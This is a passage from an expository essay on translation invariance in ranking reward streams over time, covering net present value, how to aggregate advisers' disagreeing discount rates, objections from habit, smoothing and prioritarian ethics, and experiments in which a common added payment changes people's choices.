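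Transitivity is easy to overlook because the argument uses it only when adding differences. Suppose an agent takes the cube root of the difference on each date, adds the results, and accepts the difference if the total is not negative. This rule is complete, continuous and monotone, and it satisfies translation invariance because it uses only differences, but it is not transitive. The agent accepts (1, 1, −7), since 1 + 1 − 1.91 is positive, and it accepts (1, −7, 1) and (−7, 1, 1) for the same reason. Accepting all three lowers its reward by 5 on every date.

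Without monotonicity, the weights can be negative, or all zero, in which case every stream is as good as every other.

### Net present value

An analyst who judges an investment by the difference it makes to a firm's income relies on translation invariance. Suppose a firm would earn (40, 50, 50) over three years with its old machine and (−60, 100, 110) if it bought a new one, in thousands of dollars. The difference is (−100, 50, 60). At an interest rate of 5%, the weights are 1, 1/1.05 and 1/1.05², so the new machine has a net present value of −100 + 47.6 + 54.4 = 2.0, and the firm should buy it. At 10%, the net present value is −5.0, and the firm should keep the old one. The analyst doesn't need to know the firm's total income, because any income it would earn either way cancels out.

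Sokolov (2023), in *NPV, IRR, PI, PP, and DPP*, derives this kind of formula from three conditions. He describes a project by its running balance, the total received so far minus the total paid. A net present value is a rule that gives each project a number, such that

- the value of two projects together is the sum of their values,
- a project whose balance never falls below zero never has a negative value, and
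- one unit of money received immediately is worth 1.

For a project with finitely many payments, the value must then be a weighted sum of the payments, with weights that start at 1 and never rise. They cannot rise because someone who receives 1 this year and pays back 1 next year never has a negative balance, so this year's weight must be at least as large as next year's. Most models assume that the weights never rise, but Sokolov derives it. Additivity and the condition on balances also imply continuity, so he needs no separate axiom for it. The ratio between successive weights need not be constant. *Basis of financial arithmetic from the viewpoint of the utility theory* (2013) also obtains net present value by requiring values to add up, and justifies this by the financial practice of valuing capital as the sum of its parts.

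Ranking projects by internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a project's net present value is zero, violates translation invariance. Suppose project A costs 100 and returns 120 a year later, while project B costs 1,000 and returns 1,150 a year later. Their rates of return are 20% and 15%, so A ranks higher. Now suppose the firm will also carry out a third project, which costs 1,000 and returns 1,100 over the same year, whether it chooses A or B. Including this project reverses the ranking. With A, the firm pays 1,100 in total and gets back 1,220, a return of 10.9%. With B, it pays 2,000 and gets back 2,250, a return of 12.5%.

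Sokolov still finds the internal rate of return useful when the investor doesn't know the right interest rate. Project A at least breaks even at any rate up to 20%, and B only up to 15%, so A is safer if rates rise. This doesn't show which project adds more value at a known rate. Some pairs of projects also cannot be compared this way. Sokolov proves that every profitability measure satisfying his axioms, except the net-present-value test at given weights, is undefined for some projects.

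### When advisers disagree about the discount rate

The discount rate for public projects is also unknown, but here experts disagree about it. Martin Weitzman asked 2,160 economists which rate to use for projects against climate change. Chambers and Echenique report that the average answer was 3.96%, with a standard deviation of 2.94 percentage points, and that 50 leading economists disagreed about as much. They treat this as a social choice problem in which a planner must turn a set of discount factors, one for each adviser, into one ranking.

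The planner can average the advisers' weights date by date. In their draft, Chambers and Echenique show that a complete, transitive and continuous ranking of summable streams uses such an average exactly when it satisfies translation invariance, doesn't treat all streams as equally good, and follows every comparison on which all discount factors from 0 to 1 agree. Translation invariance makes the ranking a weighted sum. The first section showed that every discounter accepts (1, −1) and (1, −2, 1). Every discounter also accepts (1, −3, 3, −1) and so on, and accepts any of these streams after any delay, so the weights must give them all a non-negative value. Felix Hausdorff proved in 1921 that the weights which do this are exactly the averages of powers of δ.

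Hyperbolic weights are among them, because if δ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average powers are 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, …. The present-biased weights 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.32, … are also an average, with 62.5% on an adviser with δ = 0.8 and 37.5% on one who cares only about the first date. The UK schedule is not such an average. The average of δ² exceeds the square of the average of δ by the variance of δ, and a constant rate over the first two years makes that variance zero. The rate would then have to stay at 3.5% forever, which it doesn't. It follows that someone using the UK schedule would reject some stream that every exponential discounter would accept.

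Averaging usually violates stationarity. In an example from their slides, Chambers and Echenique average two advisers with discount factors of 0.1 and 0.9, after scaling each adviser's weights to sum to 1. The first two average weights are 0.5 and 0.09, so the planner is almost exactly indifferent between nothing and a deal that gives 1 now and takes 5.55 on the next date. Nine dates later, the impatient adviser's weights are almost zero and each average weight is 0.9 times the one before, so the same deal is much worse than nothing.

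A planner who does not want to choose an average can instead act only when all the advisers agree. This rule satisfies both translation invariance and stationarity, but it is incomplete. The draft's axioms for this rule drop completeness and add convexity, which says that if two streams are each at least as good as a third, so is any mixture of them. Convexity replaces completeness in the step of the proof above that deals with fractions of d, because a mixture of d and the zero stream is a fraction of d. The draft also assumes the restricted stationarity described in the previous section and two technical axioms, which keep every future date relevant and make sufficiently distant dates negligible.

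Such axioms lead to discount factors and not to some other set of weightings because of stationarity. A weighting can be interpreted as a belief about when the world will end. Stationarity requires the most extreme weightings in the set to stay the same once the agent learns that the world has survived to date t, and only geometric weights do.

The cautious alternative is to judge each stream by the lowest discounted value that any adviser gives it. Chambers and Echenique multiply each discounted sum by 1 − δ, so all advisers value a constant stream at its constant reward. This rule is complete but, like the worst-date rule, satisfies only the constant-only axiom.

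The firm's new machine shows the difference between the rules. Suppose one adviser uses 5% and the other 10%.

- Averaging the two net present values, 2.0 and −5.0, gives −1.5, so the firm keeps the old machine.
- The advisers disagree, so the unanimity rule leaves the choice open.
- Under the lowest-value rule, the answer depends on what else the firm earns. Taken by itself, the difference (−100, 50, 60) has a lowest value of −0.45, from the 10% adviser, so it is worse than nothing. But the firm's whole income has a lowest value of 6.33 with the old machine and 6.43 with the new one, both from the 5% adviser, so the firm should buy.

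The common income of (40, 50, 50) changed the decision because it changed which adviser was more pessimistic. A common stream can have this effect even if it pays only on a date where the options agree. Chambers and Echenique note that with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the rule ranks (0, 1, 0) above (0, 0, 2), but adding 5 to the first date of both reverses the ranking, putting (5, 0, 2) above (5, 1, 0).

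In another example, which appears in the slides and in Mapping Ignorance's *How to choose a discount rate for long term public policies*, a planner prefers (10, 8) to (14, 4) but (14, 1004) to (10, 1008), because the second generation needs help only in the first pair. This violation of translation invariance is understandable, but the lowest-value rule doesn't allow it, contrary to the slides. Compared with (10, 8), the stream (14, 4) has 4 more on the first date and 4 less on the second, so every adviser with a discount factor below 1 prefers it, and the rule therefore ranks it higher too.

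The published paper replaces the unanimity rule with a "multi-utilitarian" one, according to its abstract (Chambers and Echenique). The planner considers several ways of averaging the advisers' valuations and judges each stream by the least favorable average. In the slides, this rule follows from continuity, convexity, agreement with unanimous advisers, and invariance to rescaling both streams and adding the same constant to them. Full translation invariance leaves only one average. If the planner instead adopts stationarity for indifferences with constant streams, along with the axiom that keeps future dates relevant, the lowest-value rule follows. *On multiple discount rates and present bias* extends that rule to advisers with present-biased weights.

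### Variational discounting

The lowest-value rule gives every adviser in its set an equal chance to block a project. Dong-Xuan and Bich let the planner trust some more than others. Their variational discounting rule assigns each discount factor δ a cost c(δ), which is zero for a fully trusted factor and infinite for one that the planner ignores. It values a stream x, with dates numbered from 0, at the minimum over δ of

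(1 − δ)(x0 + δx1 + δ²x2 + …) + c(δ).

A higher cost makes a factor less likely to produce the minimum, so its adviser has less influence.

Under the main axiom, if adding d to the planner's current stream is no loss, then adding d one date later is no loss either. Apart from technical conditions, the only other requirements are a preference for smoothing and invariance to adding the same constant stream to both options. The rule doesn't need scale invariance. Suppose the planner fully trusts δ = 0.2, adds a penalty of 1 to any value calculated with δ = 0.8, and ignores all other discount factors. A single immediate reward of 2.5 is then worth the smaller of 2 and 0.5 + 1, which is 1.5, so it beats a constant reward of 1 forever. If both are multiplied by 10, the immediate reward is worth only 6, against 10 for the constant one. Because the penalty stays fixed as rewards grow, the less trusted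 discount factor has little influence when the stakes are small and nearly its full influence when they are large.

| Rule | Complete | Common streams that never change a ranking | Scale invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One discount factor | yes | all | yes |
| Average of the advisers' weights | yes | all | yes |
| Unanimity | no | all | yes |
| Lowest discounted value | yes | constant | yes |
| Lowest of several averages | yes | constant | yes |
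| Variational discounting | yes | constant | no |

The entries for the last three rules describe the general case, since each rule includes a single discount factor as a special case. Dong-Xuan and Bich show how further axioms lead back to a single factor. Adding scale invariance forces every cost to be zero or infinite, which gives the lowest-value rule. Adding translation invariance and strong Pareto as well leaves one exponential discount factor, whereas Chambers and Echenique's axioms for averaging allow a mixture. The difference comes from the delay axiom. Under translation invariance, it requires that a stream at least as good as nothing stays so when delayed. For a complete weighted sum with positive weights, this makes the weights geometric.

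## Arguments for and against when rewards are certain

An agent that accepts translation invariance, along with completeness, continuity and monotonicity, must rank finite streams by a weighted sum. Someone who dislikes that result will probably question translation invariance first, because the other three assumptions alone also allow the square-root agent and many others. In the arguments below, the agent knows for certain what rewards each option brings.

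### Only differences matter

Lauwers and Vallentyne argue from the way additive theories of value already work:

1. With finitely many locations, an additive theory ranks one world at least as high as another exactly when its total value is at least as great.
2. This happens exactly when the differences between the two worlds, location by location, sum to zero or more. The theory therefore never needs the totals themselves.
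3. A theory that needs only differences in finite worlds should need only differences in infinite ones, where the totals may not exist.

For finite streams, step 1 already implies translation invariance, so the argument doesn't help someone who is still deciding whether to add rewards up. Lauwers and Vallentyne address only readers who already accept adding them up. Even for infinite worlds, they call their claim controversial and say that a critic can consistently deny it.

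Supporters of translation invariance also argue that if value has no natural zero, a ranking should not depend on where we put the zero. Even if value does have a natural zero, a point that separates good from bad, an additive theory does not use it, because only gains and losses affect the ranking.

The first half of this argument supports only a weaker condition than full translation invariance. The zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary, but moving it changes the reading in every city by the same amount, so Cairo is still warmer than Oslo. If welfare is like temperature, the arbitrary zero shows only that adding the same constant at every location should make no difference, and the worst-date rule satisfies that condition. Full translation invariance requires that we be able to move each location's zero separately, which makes sense only if we can compare people's gains but not their levels.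 Jonsson and Voorneveld describe it as an assumption about how to compare different people's utilities. Someone who thinks that a starving person is worse off than a comfortable one, and that this matters to the ranking, can agree that the zero is arbitrary and still reject full translation invariance.

### Deciding without knowing the rest

People usually know what difference a decision will make better than they know everything else they will receive. If the right choice depended on everything else, they would have to forecast all their future income before making even a minor decision. This seems too much to demand, and an agent that satisfies translation invariance never has to do it.

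But a fact can be relevant even when it is hard to find out. A doctor who prescribes a drug asks what other medicines the patient takes, even though it would be easier not to, because the effects of two drugs don't simply add up.

Separability gives the agent much of the same convenience. To decide whether to give up 11 in 2031 for 10 in 2030, the square-root agent needs to know only its income in those two years. The only further convenience of translation invariance is that the agent wouldn't need to know those two incomes either.

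If the square-root agent has 10,000 in some year, a further 100 lowers the value of each extra unit in that year by only about half a per cent, so small projects will rarely change how it should rank other small projects. This justifies ignoring background income as an approximation, but the approximation fails when the common stream is large compared with what the agent already has.

### Offers judged one at a time

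A stronger argument is that violating the condition harms the agent. Suppose the square-root agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, already has (16, 16), which it values at 7.6. Someone offers it 9 more this year in exchange for 7 less next year. It accepts, because (25, 9) is worth 7.7. Someone else then makes the same offer. If the agent again compares the offer with its original (16, 16), it accepts again and ends up with (34, 2), worth only 7.1. Accepting both offers leaves it worse off than refusing both, even though either one alone would have been an improvement.

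This can't happen under translation invariance, because the sum of two acceptable differences is always acceptable.

The loss can also be one that anybody would recognise, whatever their preferences. Suppose the square-root agent has nothing to begin with and faces two choices:

- It chooses (10, 0), worth 3.16, over (0, 12), worth 3.12.
- It chooses (20, 11), worth 7.46, over (40, 0), worth 6.32.

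Together, these choices give it (30, 11). The two options it rejected would have given it (40, 12), which is more on both dates.

Any agent with continuous and monotone preferences is open to such a loss if adding a common stream can reverse one of its strict preferences. Suppose it prefers u to v, but v + w to u + w. If it makes the two choices separately, it receives u + v + w in total. The rejected options, v and u + w, add up to the same total. If both rejected options were better on every date by a small enough amount, the agent would still reject them, and would end up with less on every date than it could have had.

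A similar result holds for gambles. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a person who evaluates each decision separately. Unless the person's willingness to take a given gamble is the same at every level of wealth, there are two independent decisions in which the person will choose a dominated combination. A combination is dominated if another available one gives at least as high a chance of ending up with any given amount or more, and a higher chance for some amounts.

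The argument for translation invariance has these premises:

1. If an agent violates the condition by reversing a strict preference, there are choices that it will make badly if it judges each one separately.
2. The agent does judge each one separately.
3. It is irrational to choose less on every date when more was available.

The second premise is the doubtful one. The square-root agent values an offer differently depending on what else it has, so it has no reason to ignore its holdings. If it keeps track of them, after the first exchange it compares (34, 2) with (25, 9) and refuses the second exchange. An agent that does this never accepts an offer that leaves it worse off. Judging offers separately is safe only for agents that already satisfy translation invariance, so we can't assume it in an argument meant to persuade everybody else.

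Keeping track of holdings doesn't remove every disadvantage. Suppose the agent faces the pair of choices above one after the other and does not expect the second. It takes (10, 0). It then compares (30, 11), worth 8.46, with (50, 0), worth 7.07, and takes (30, 11). It could have had (40, 12), but only by foreseeing the second choice. An agent that satisfies translation invariance doesn't need to track its holdings or foresee later choices, because picking the best option each time also produces the best total. This is useful for a forgetful agent, or for a company whose departments decide separately. But the agent that took (30, 11) lacked information, and it made no mistake that it could have noticed at the time.

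### Diminishing value

The usual objection to translation invariance is that people value an extra unit of a good less when they already have a lot of it. The square-root agent reverses its choices for this reason. There are two replies, which apply in different situations.

If the rewards are money, borrowing and saving can make the objection irrelevant. The person in the first section had to spend money in the year it arrived. Suppose instead that the person can borrow or save any amount at 5% interest. A deal that brings 10 this year and costs 11 next year then has a present value of 10 − 11/1.05, or about −0.48. Without the deal, the person can afford any pattern of spending that the deal would allow and have 0.48 left over, so they should refuse it regardless of the amount and timing of their other income. At 15% interest, the present value is about 0.43 and the person should accept.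 Translation invariance therefore holds for money even though the person's welfare depends on the square root of spending. The market interest rate determines how much weight each year's money gets, and the person's patience affects only when they spend it. This reply fails if borrowing costs more than saving earns, and it doesn't apply to rewards that nobody can move from one date to another, such as health or the welfare of different generations.

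The other reply is that the streams should record utility, like the welfare streams in the first section. The common payments that reversed the square-root agent's choices would then add different amounts of utility to the two options, so they wouldn't count as common streams.

Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that if a complete, transitive and continuous ranking is separable and depends on the rewards at three or more dates, it ranks streams by a sum u1(x1) + u2(x2) + …, with one function for each date. Such a ranking satisfies translation invariance if each date's reward is measured by that date's function. Leximin is separable but not continuous, and no increasing rescaling of rewards makes it satisfy translation invariance.

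Rescaling the rewards date by date can't make a ranking satisfy translation invariance if the ranking is not separable. Rescaling doesn't change which dates two options agree on, so a ranking that satisfied translation invariance on the new scale would be separable on that scale and therefore on the old one too. We can therefore test whether the rescaling reply works against an objection by changing a reward that both options share and checking whether the preference reverses.

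### Habit

Discounted utility ignores the fact that earlier consumption can change how much people value consuming now. *Predicting Utility Under Satiation and Habituation* describes effects in both directions. A rich dinner is less attractive after a heavy lunch, but people value sushi or classical music more as they get used to it.

Suppose that a person's welfare each year is the square root of the amount by which this year's consumption exceeds half of last year's, that consumption before the first year was zero, and that the person adds up welfare without discounting. If first-year consumption is 0, the person prefers (0, 4, 11), worth 2 + 3 = 5, to (0, 8, 8), worth 2.83 + 2 = 4.83. Raising first-year consumption to 8 adds 2.83 to the first year's welfare under both options. But the remaining two years are then worth 0 + 3 = 3 in (8, 4, 11) and 2 + 2 = 4 in (8, 8, 8), so the person switches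 to the second option, because someone used to consuming 8 gets no welfare from 4 the next year.

The preference reversed although the change affected only a date on which the options agree. No rescaling date by date can remove this violation.

The violation arises from the square root, which makes the person care more about a drop when consumption is already close to the habitual level. With habit but no square root, the person's total welfare would be x1 + (x2 − ½x1) + (x3 − ½x2), which is the weighted sum ½x1 + ½x2 + x3 and satisfies translation invariance.

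The person ignores some common streams. Adding (8, 4, 2) to both original options gives (8, 8, 13) and (8, 12, 10). The added 4 exactly offsets the habit created by the added 8, and the added 2 exactly offsets the habit created by the added 4. After the first year, the two options are still worth 5 and 4.83, so the person still prefers the first. Rozen (2010), in *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation*, uses compensation to build an axiomatic theory of how an agent may be weaned from its habits. *On the Axiomatization of the Satiation and Habit Formation Utility Models* derives a general model of habit and satiation from a condition called "shifted difference independence".

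The person in the example makes no mistake about the future, so a defender of translation invariance can't easily dismiss habit as a weakness that a rational agent should overcome. *Habits and the Anomalies in Intertemporal Choice* studies people who correctly predict how their habits will form and who carry out their plans, and it treats their preferences as rational. Economists who ignore habit may also misread what people want. Auer (2026), in *When Do Habits Matter?*, points out that the price of a habit-forming good reflects its effect on later satisfaction as well as the pleasure it gives now.

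The defender of translation invariance can still keep the condition by treating each year's welfare, rather than its consumption, as the reward, since the person ranks streams of welfare by their sum. But each year's welfare depends on two years' consumption, so this is a larger change than putting each year's consumption on a new scale.

### Smooth streams

Some agents dislike ups and downs for their own sake. In *Expectation and Variation in Multi-Period Decisions*, Gilboa (1989) describes a decision maker who gives equal weight to four periods, each with a high or low payoff. Changing level is a burden, such as the strain of changing one's standard of living or, for a firm, the expense of reorganising production, so the decision maker prefers one change to three.

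If the high payoff is 20 units of utility and the low payoff is 0, the decision maker prefers (20, 20, 0, 0), which changes once, to (20, 0, 20, 0), which changes three times. Adding (−20, 0, 0, 20) to both streams gives (0, 20, 0, 20), which changes three times, and (0, 0, 20, 20), which changes once, so the preference reverses.

These rewards are already utilities, and rescaling them again doesn't explain the preferences. The addition changes only the first and fourth periods, where the options agree, yet it changes the preference, so the ranking isn't separable. Gilboa notes that neither a concave utility function nor a different one for each period can explain the preferences.

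Gilboa's alternative keeps the weighted sum but adds a bonus or penalty for each change in utility from one period to the next. With weights of 1 and a penalty of a quarter of each change, (20, 20, 0, 0) is worth 40 − 5 = 35 and (20, 0, 20, 0) is worth 40 − 15 = 25. He derives this formula by weakening separability. The agent must still ignore the level of a block of shared rewards, but only if the options also share the rewards just before and after the block, and those rewards stay fixed. Changing the block then alters the fluctuations in both options by the same amount.

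Gilboa considers the reply that adjustment costs belong in the payoffs. If we deduct them, the two original options become (20, 20, −5, 0) and (20, −5, 15, −5), which sum to 35 and 25. He warns that this may hide the structure of the preferences, though he doesn't say it is wrong. Deducting the costs also makes one period's payoff depend on the previous period's, as with habit.

*A Model of Utility Smoothing* (Wakai, 2008) gives another explanation for the wish to spread good and bad outcomes evenly. The agent compares its current utility with an average of its future utility, and discounts an improvement more heavily than a decline. *Dynamically Consistent Intertemporal Dual-Self Expected Utility* (Mononen, 2024) writes the value of a stream as its first utility plus a discount factor times the difference between the value of the remaining stream and that first utility. Suppose the factor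 is 0.5 for improvements and 0.8 for declines. For streams of three dates, the agent values (20, 0, 0) at 4 and (10, 15, 0) at 4.4. If the shared last reward is 60 instead of 0, the values are 25 and 23.75, so the agent switches from the second option to the first. A shared reward has again changed the choice, and rescaling can't prevent this.

Mononen cites evidence from George Loewenstein of the same kind of reversal. People prefer to have one good outcome second rather than first when the third outcome is bad, but prefer the reverse when the third is good.

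An agent of Wakai's kind can still carry out its plans. It lets a shared future affect its choices but not a shared past. Mononen argues for ignoring the shared past on the grounds that both options bring the same rewards until they diverge, so those rewards give no reason to prefer one to the other. This requirement is more restrictive for Gilboa's model, which belongs to the Choquet expected utility class. Mononen proves that over infinitely many dates, under standard continuity and monotonicity assumptions, a ranking in that class that ignores the shared past must be a weighted sum of utilities, with no penalty for changes.

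But ignoring the past isn't always sensible. A firm that pays to change its output needs to know last year's output to work out this year's costs, and a person with a habit is in the same position. Both can plan consistently as long as they take the past into account.

An agent who dislikes fluctuations strongly enough would turn down a free reward. If the penalty is 0.6 per unit of change instead of 0.25, raising (10, 10, 10) to (10, 11, 10) adds 1 to the payoffs but 1.2 to the penalties. Gilboa's theorem excludes this, because the weight on each period must be at least as large as the combined penalties for changes into and out of it. Wakai (2011), in *Modeling nonmonotone preferences*, models agents who do have such preferences. They violate strong Pareto as well as translation invariance, and their preferences are harder to defend than a mild taste for smoothness.

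### Priority for the worse off

When the dates are generations or people, the rewards may already measure how well each person's life goes. An objector can then take the prioritarian view that a unit of welfare matters more when it goes to someone badly off, even though every unit is the same size for the person who receives it. Pivato (2018), in *Rank-additive population axiology*, represents this view by a sum of φ(x_i), where x_i is the lifetime utility of person i and φ rises more and more slowly.

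This has the same mathematical form as the square-root agent, so measuring each person's reward by φ(x_i) restores translation invariance. But this reply is much less convincing here than it was for money. Money and welfare are different things, and a person's health or mood might show us how much welfare 10 or 20 buys. φ(x_i) is the importance the prioritarian gives to a person's welfare, and it doesn't correspond to anything in that person's life. The new scale therefore builds in the prioritarian view that translation invariance was supposed to exclude.

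Other egalitarian rankings violate translation invariance however welfare is rescaled. One rule that Pivato discusses orders people by welfare, gives each rank its own weight and adds up the weighted welfare. Suppose the weights for three people are 3 for the worst off, 2 for the middle and 1 for the best off. If the third person has 0, the rule places (6, 6, 0), worth 18, above (2, 13, 0), worth 17. If the third person has 20, it places (2, 13, 20), worth 52, above (6, 6, 20), worth 50. The third person is equally well off under both options, but changing that person's welfare changes the ranks of the other two, and so their weights.

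One may doubt that a bystander's welfare should matter in this way. Under such rules, adding the same people to two populations can change how the two are ranked, and Pivato regards this closely related feature as a major problem. The objection from priority is safer in its separable form, which counts only the welfare of the people the choice affects.

Gilboa gives an example where the pattern matters even though the planner has no bias towards anyone. Four groups of employees, fair-haired and dark-haired in each of two cities, receive high or low salaries. A planner may reasonably want to avoid having all the badly paid employees in one city. If the first two groups live in the same city, the planner prefers (20, 0, 20, 0) to (20, 20, 0, 0). Adding (−20, 0, 0, 20) to both turns them into (0, 0, 20, 20) and (0, 20, 0, 20), and the planner now prefers the second. This planner has the opposite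 preferences to the decision maker who disliked changes, but reverses them for a similar reason. Both care about which locations are next to each other, which a sum of separate values leaves out.

### A zero that means something

Zero utility usually has a meaning in population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Pivato sets zero at the lower limit of a life worth living, so a person with positive lifetime utility is better off existing, and a person with negative lifetime utility would have been better off never existing.

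Someone might give extra weight to lives below the natural zero, for example by counting negative utility double. Then (1, 10), worth 11, is better than (5, 5), worth 10. If each person loses 5 in both outcomes, the order reverses, because (−4, 5) is worth −3 and (0, 0) is worth 0. This violates even the version of the condition restricted to constant common streams, which the worst-date rule satisfies. Lauwers and Vallentyne's answer, that an additive theory doesn't need the natural zero, will not persuade someone who thinks that a life of suffering is bad in a way that a less happy life is not. But the ranking is separable, so it satisfies translation invariance if utilities are rescaled by doubling all the negative ones.

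Translation invariance has a further consequence if people who don't exist also count as locations with value 0, as they do in one of Pivato's two frameworks. Suppose Alice exists with utility 5 in one outcome and doesn't exist in the other, and everyone else is equally well off in both. Adding 3 at Alice's location gives her 8 in the first outcome and 3 in the second. Translation invariance then implies that creating Alice with utility 5 is an improvement if and only if raising her utility from 3 to 8 is. Many people think there is a strong reason to make an existing person happier but little or no reason to create a happy person. They have to reject either translation invariance in this framework or the use of 0 for people who don't exist.

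Translation invariance, combined with finite anonymity and strong Pareto, makes the framework purely utilitarian. Only finitely many people ever exist, so any two outcomes differ at finitely many locations and must be ranked by total utility. Ten billion people with utility 100 each have a total of one trillion. A hundred trillion people with utility 0.02 each have a total of two trillion, so their world ranks as better even though their lives are barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion.

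Giving up translation invariance isn't enough to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Pivato notes that every rule that sums φ(x_i) leads to it, because enough lives with a tiny positive value eventually outweigh any fixed total. Rank weights can avoid it in this framework if they shrink so quickly, from the happiest person downwards, that their sum is finite. Extra lives barely worth living then add less and less. But such a rule gives the greatest weight to the happiest people, the reverse of what a prioritarian wants, so Pivato turns to rules that apply a different curve at each rank.

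### What the rescaled condition still rules out

The reply that rewards should be measured in utility may save translation invariance by leaving it with no content, depending on who is allowed to choose the scale and how.

Suppose a defender of translation invariance may choose any increasing scale for each date, but each date's reward must depend only on what happens on that date. For continuous rankings with at least three dates that matter, translation invariance then amounts to separability. This still rules out the preferences of people with habits, people who dislike fluctuations and planners who use rank weights. But translation invariance no longer restricts how quickly the value of a good falls or how much priority the worse off should have. A person who doesn't care whether a gain comes in a year when they have 10 units or a year when they have 20 satisfies the rescaled condition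 just as well as a person who strongly prefers to receive it in the poorer year.

The condition has its full force again if the scale is fixed independently before anyone compares the streams, such as when rewards are amounts of money or scores on a welfare measure that both sides accept. A utilitarian and a prioritarian who agree on every person's score can then disagree about translation invariance, and neither can settle the disagreement by choosing new units.

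If the reward on a date may also depend on what happens on other dates, translation invariance excludes almost no rankings. If a function V represents a ranking, so that u ≿ v exactly when V(u) ≥ V(v), we can redescribe each stream u as giving a reward of V(u) on the first date and 0 afterwards. The ranking then compares streams by their sums of redescribed rewards, so it satisfies translation invariance whatever V is. Someone who redescribes rewards across dates therefore needs a reason for assigning a reward to one date rather than another.

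In *Memorable Consumption*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2016) consider goods that people go on enjoying after the event, such as a honeymoon or a vacation. It is reasonable to record some of a honeymoon's utility in later years, because the couple enjoy remembering it then. A stream of yearly spending would put the whole benefit in the year of the trip, and using a different utility scale for each year's spending could not move any of it to later years.

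## Whether people's choices obey the condition

If people obeyed translation invariance, adding the same payment to both options would not change how many choose each, except by chance. Researchers test this by randomly dividing people into two groups. One group chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger reward later, and the other makes the same choice with the same extra payment added to both options. In most of the experiments below, the extra payment made people more willing to wait.

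### A small payment in both options

In *Scope Insensitivity and the "Mere Token" Effect*, Urminsky and Kivetz (2011) asked 311 adults in an online survey to choose between $300 in one week and $900 in one year. 38% chose the $900. When both options also included $50 in three days, 52% did. In 18 comparisons with different amounts and dates, adding the extra payment always increased the share choosing the larger, later payment, by 10 percentage points on average.

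The size of the payment did not seem to matter. Another 1,459 people faced the same choice, this time explicitly hypothetical, with either nothing extra or a payment of $10, $50, $100 or $200 in one day added to both options. All four payments made people more willing to wait, and the differences between their effects were not statistically significant.

In a choice between $300 in a week and $1,000 in a year, adding $100 in three days to both options raised the share who waited from 58% to 79%. If the longer options had simply confused people into choosing more at random, the share would have moved towards 50%. The effect also appeared when 52 students answered both versions. They marked the strength of their preference on a 110 mm line, and the average mark moved from 63 to 74 mm, towards the later reward.

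These results violate separability as well as translation invariance, because the researchers added the $50 to the third day, when neither option originally paid anything. Even the square-root agent would ignore the $50, and hyperbolic discounting doesn't explain the change either.

A similar experiment with a credit card isn't a test of translation invariance. Participants imagined owing $600 and chose between paying it all now and paying nothing now, at a cost of $10 in interest. In the control group, 11% put off paying. When the card required a minimum payment of $20, 27% put off paying the rest. Urminsky and Kivetz describe the $20 as added to both options, but the full payment already included it, so the requirement changed only the second option.

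Urminsky and Kivetz found the same effect with lotteries. Of 773 people, some chose between the lotteries alone, and 30% of them preferred a 30% chance of $1,000 to a 50% chance of $300. Among those for whom both options also included $100 for certain, 45% did. Diminishing utility could explain this, because winning nothing is less bad for someone who is sure of $100. Urminsky and Kivetz reject this explanation, arguing that it predicts the opposite of the pattern they found in another experiment. In that experiment, people chose between a 50% chance of $1,000 and a 90% chance of a smaller prize. Adding $50 for certain to both options raised the share choosing the riskier option by 20 percentage points when the smaller prize was $100, but had no significant effect when it was $300 or $600.

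### Losses, later payments and dinners

In *Introducing upfront losses as well as gains decreases impatience in intertemporal choices*, Jiang, Hu and Zhu (2014) added an immediate loss instead. They gave 209 Chinese undergraduates four choices, such as 210 yuan in one week or about 250 yuan a month later. For half the students, both options also began with a loss (11 yuan in this example). The loss made students more willing to wait. In a second experiment, 106 students answered both versions, and the loss was 5 yuan larger in the later option. The students still became more willing to wait, even though the larger loss should have made waiting less attractive. An immediate gain had the same effect on another 171 students. All the amounts were hypothetical, partly because the researchers could not make students pay losses of up to several thousand yuan.

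In *Introducing money at any time can reduce discounting in intertemporal choices*, Sun and Jiang (2015) moved the extra payment to other dates, again with hypothetical money. In one experiment, 73 students chose between 210 yuan in one week and 250 yuan in five weeks, with a loss of 11 yuan in three weeks added to both options. In another, with 199 students, the loss came after both rewards and was slightly larger in the later option. Two further experiments, with 119 and 141 students, used gains instead of losses. The added loss or gain made students more willing to wait in all four experiments. *Introducing Upfront Money Can Decrease Discounting in Intertemporal Choices with Losses* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) reports that an immediate payment also reduced discounting when both options were losses.

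A well-known dinner experiment tests a slightly different condition, separability. Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, asked people to plan five weekends. Most preferred to have a fancy French dinner on the third weekend rather than the first if they would eat at home on all the others. This preference largely disappeared when both plans ended with a lobster dinner instead of a meal at home. The researchers changed only a meal that both plans shared, whereas translation invariance also covers additions on dates where the plans differ. People who change their minds in this way therefore violate translation invariance too.

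### What could explain the reversals

One possibility is that people add the extra payment to each reward and compare the totals. Jiang and colleagues suppose that a person waits only if the later total is at least some fixed multiple of the sooner one. Without an extra payment, the ratio of later to sooner is 250/210, or 1.190. An extra gain of 11 lowers it to 261/221, or 1.181, and a loss of 11 raises it to 239/199, or 1.201. Gains should therefore make people less willing to wait, and diminishing utility strengthens this prediction, but in the experiments gains made people more willing to wait. Losses also made people more willing to wait, as predicted, but they still did so when the researchers made them roughly proportional to the rewards, so that subtracting them could not raise the ratio.

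Alternatively, people might put money that arrives soon into one mental account and money that arrives late into another, with diminishing utility in each. The extra payment would then be worth less when it joins the sooner reward in the same account. If utility is the square root of money, $100 adds 10 to an empty account, 4.1 to one with $100 and 1.6 to one with $900. The payment should therefore increase the appeal of the later option most when the sooner reward is large. Urminsky and Kivetz tested this with 3,139 people, who chose between $1,000 in a year and a sooner reward of $100 to $900. Adding $100 raised the share who waited by 21 points when the sooner reward was $300, but had no effect when it was $900. This is weaker evidence against separate accounts than it seems, because the payment can change the choices only of people who were nearly indifferent. When the sooner reward was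 $900, only 15% waited even without the payment, so few people may have been close to switching.

Urminsky and Kivetz argue that a small immediate payment satisfies the desire for money now, which makes it easier to wait for the rest. This fits their finding that the size of the payment doesn't matter. The effect was 16 points when people had a 75% chance of receiving their chosen option, but only 5 points when the chance was 10%. They attribute this difference to a weaker inner conflict over unlikely rewards, but it was not significant at the 5% level. Jiang and colleagues point out that the explanation also fails for immediate losses, which should make people want money now even more.

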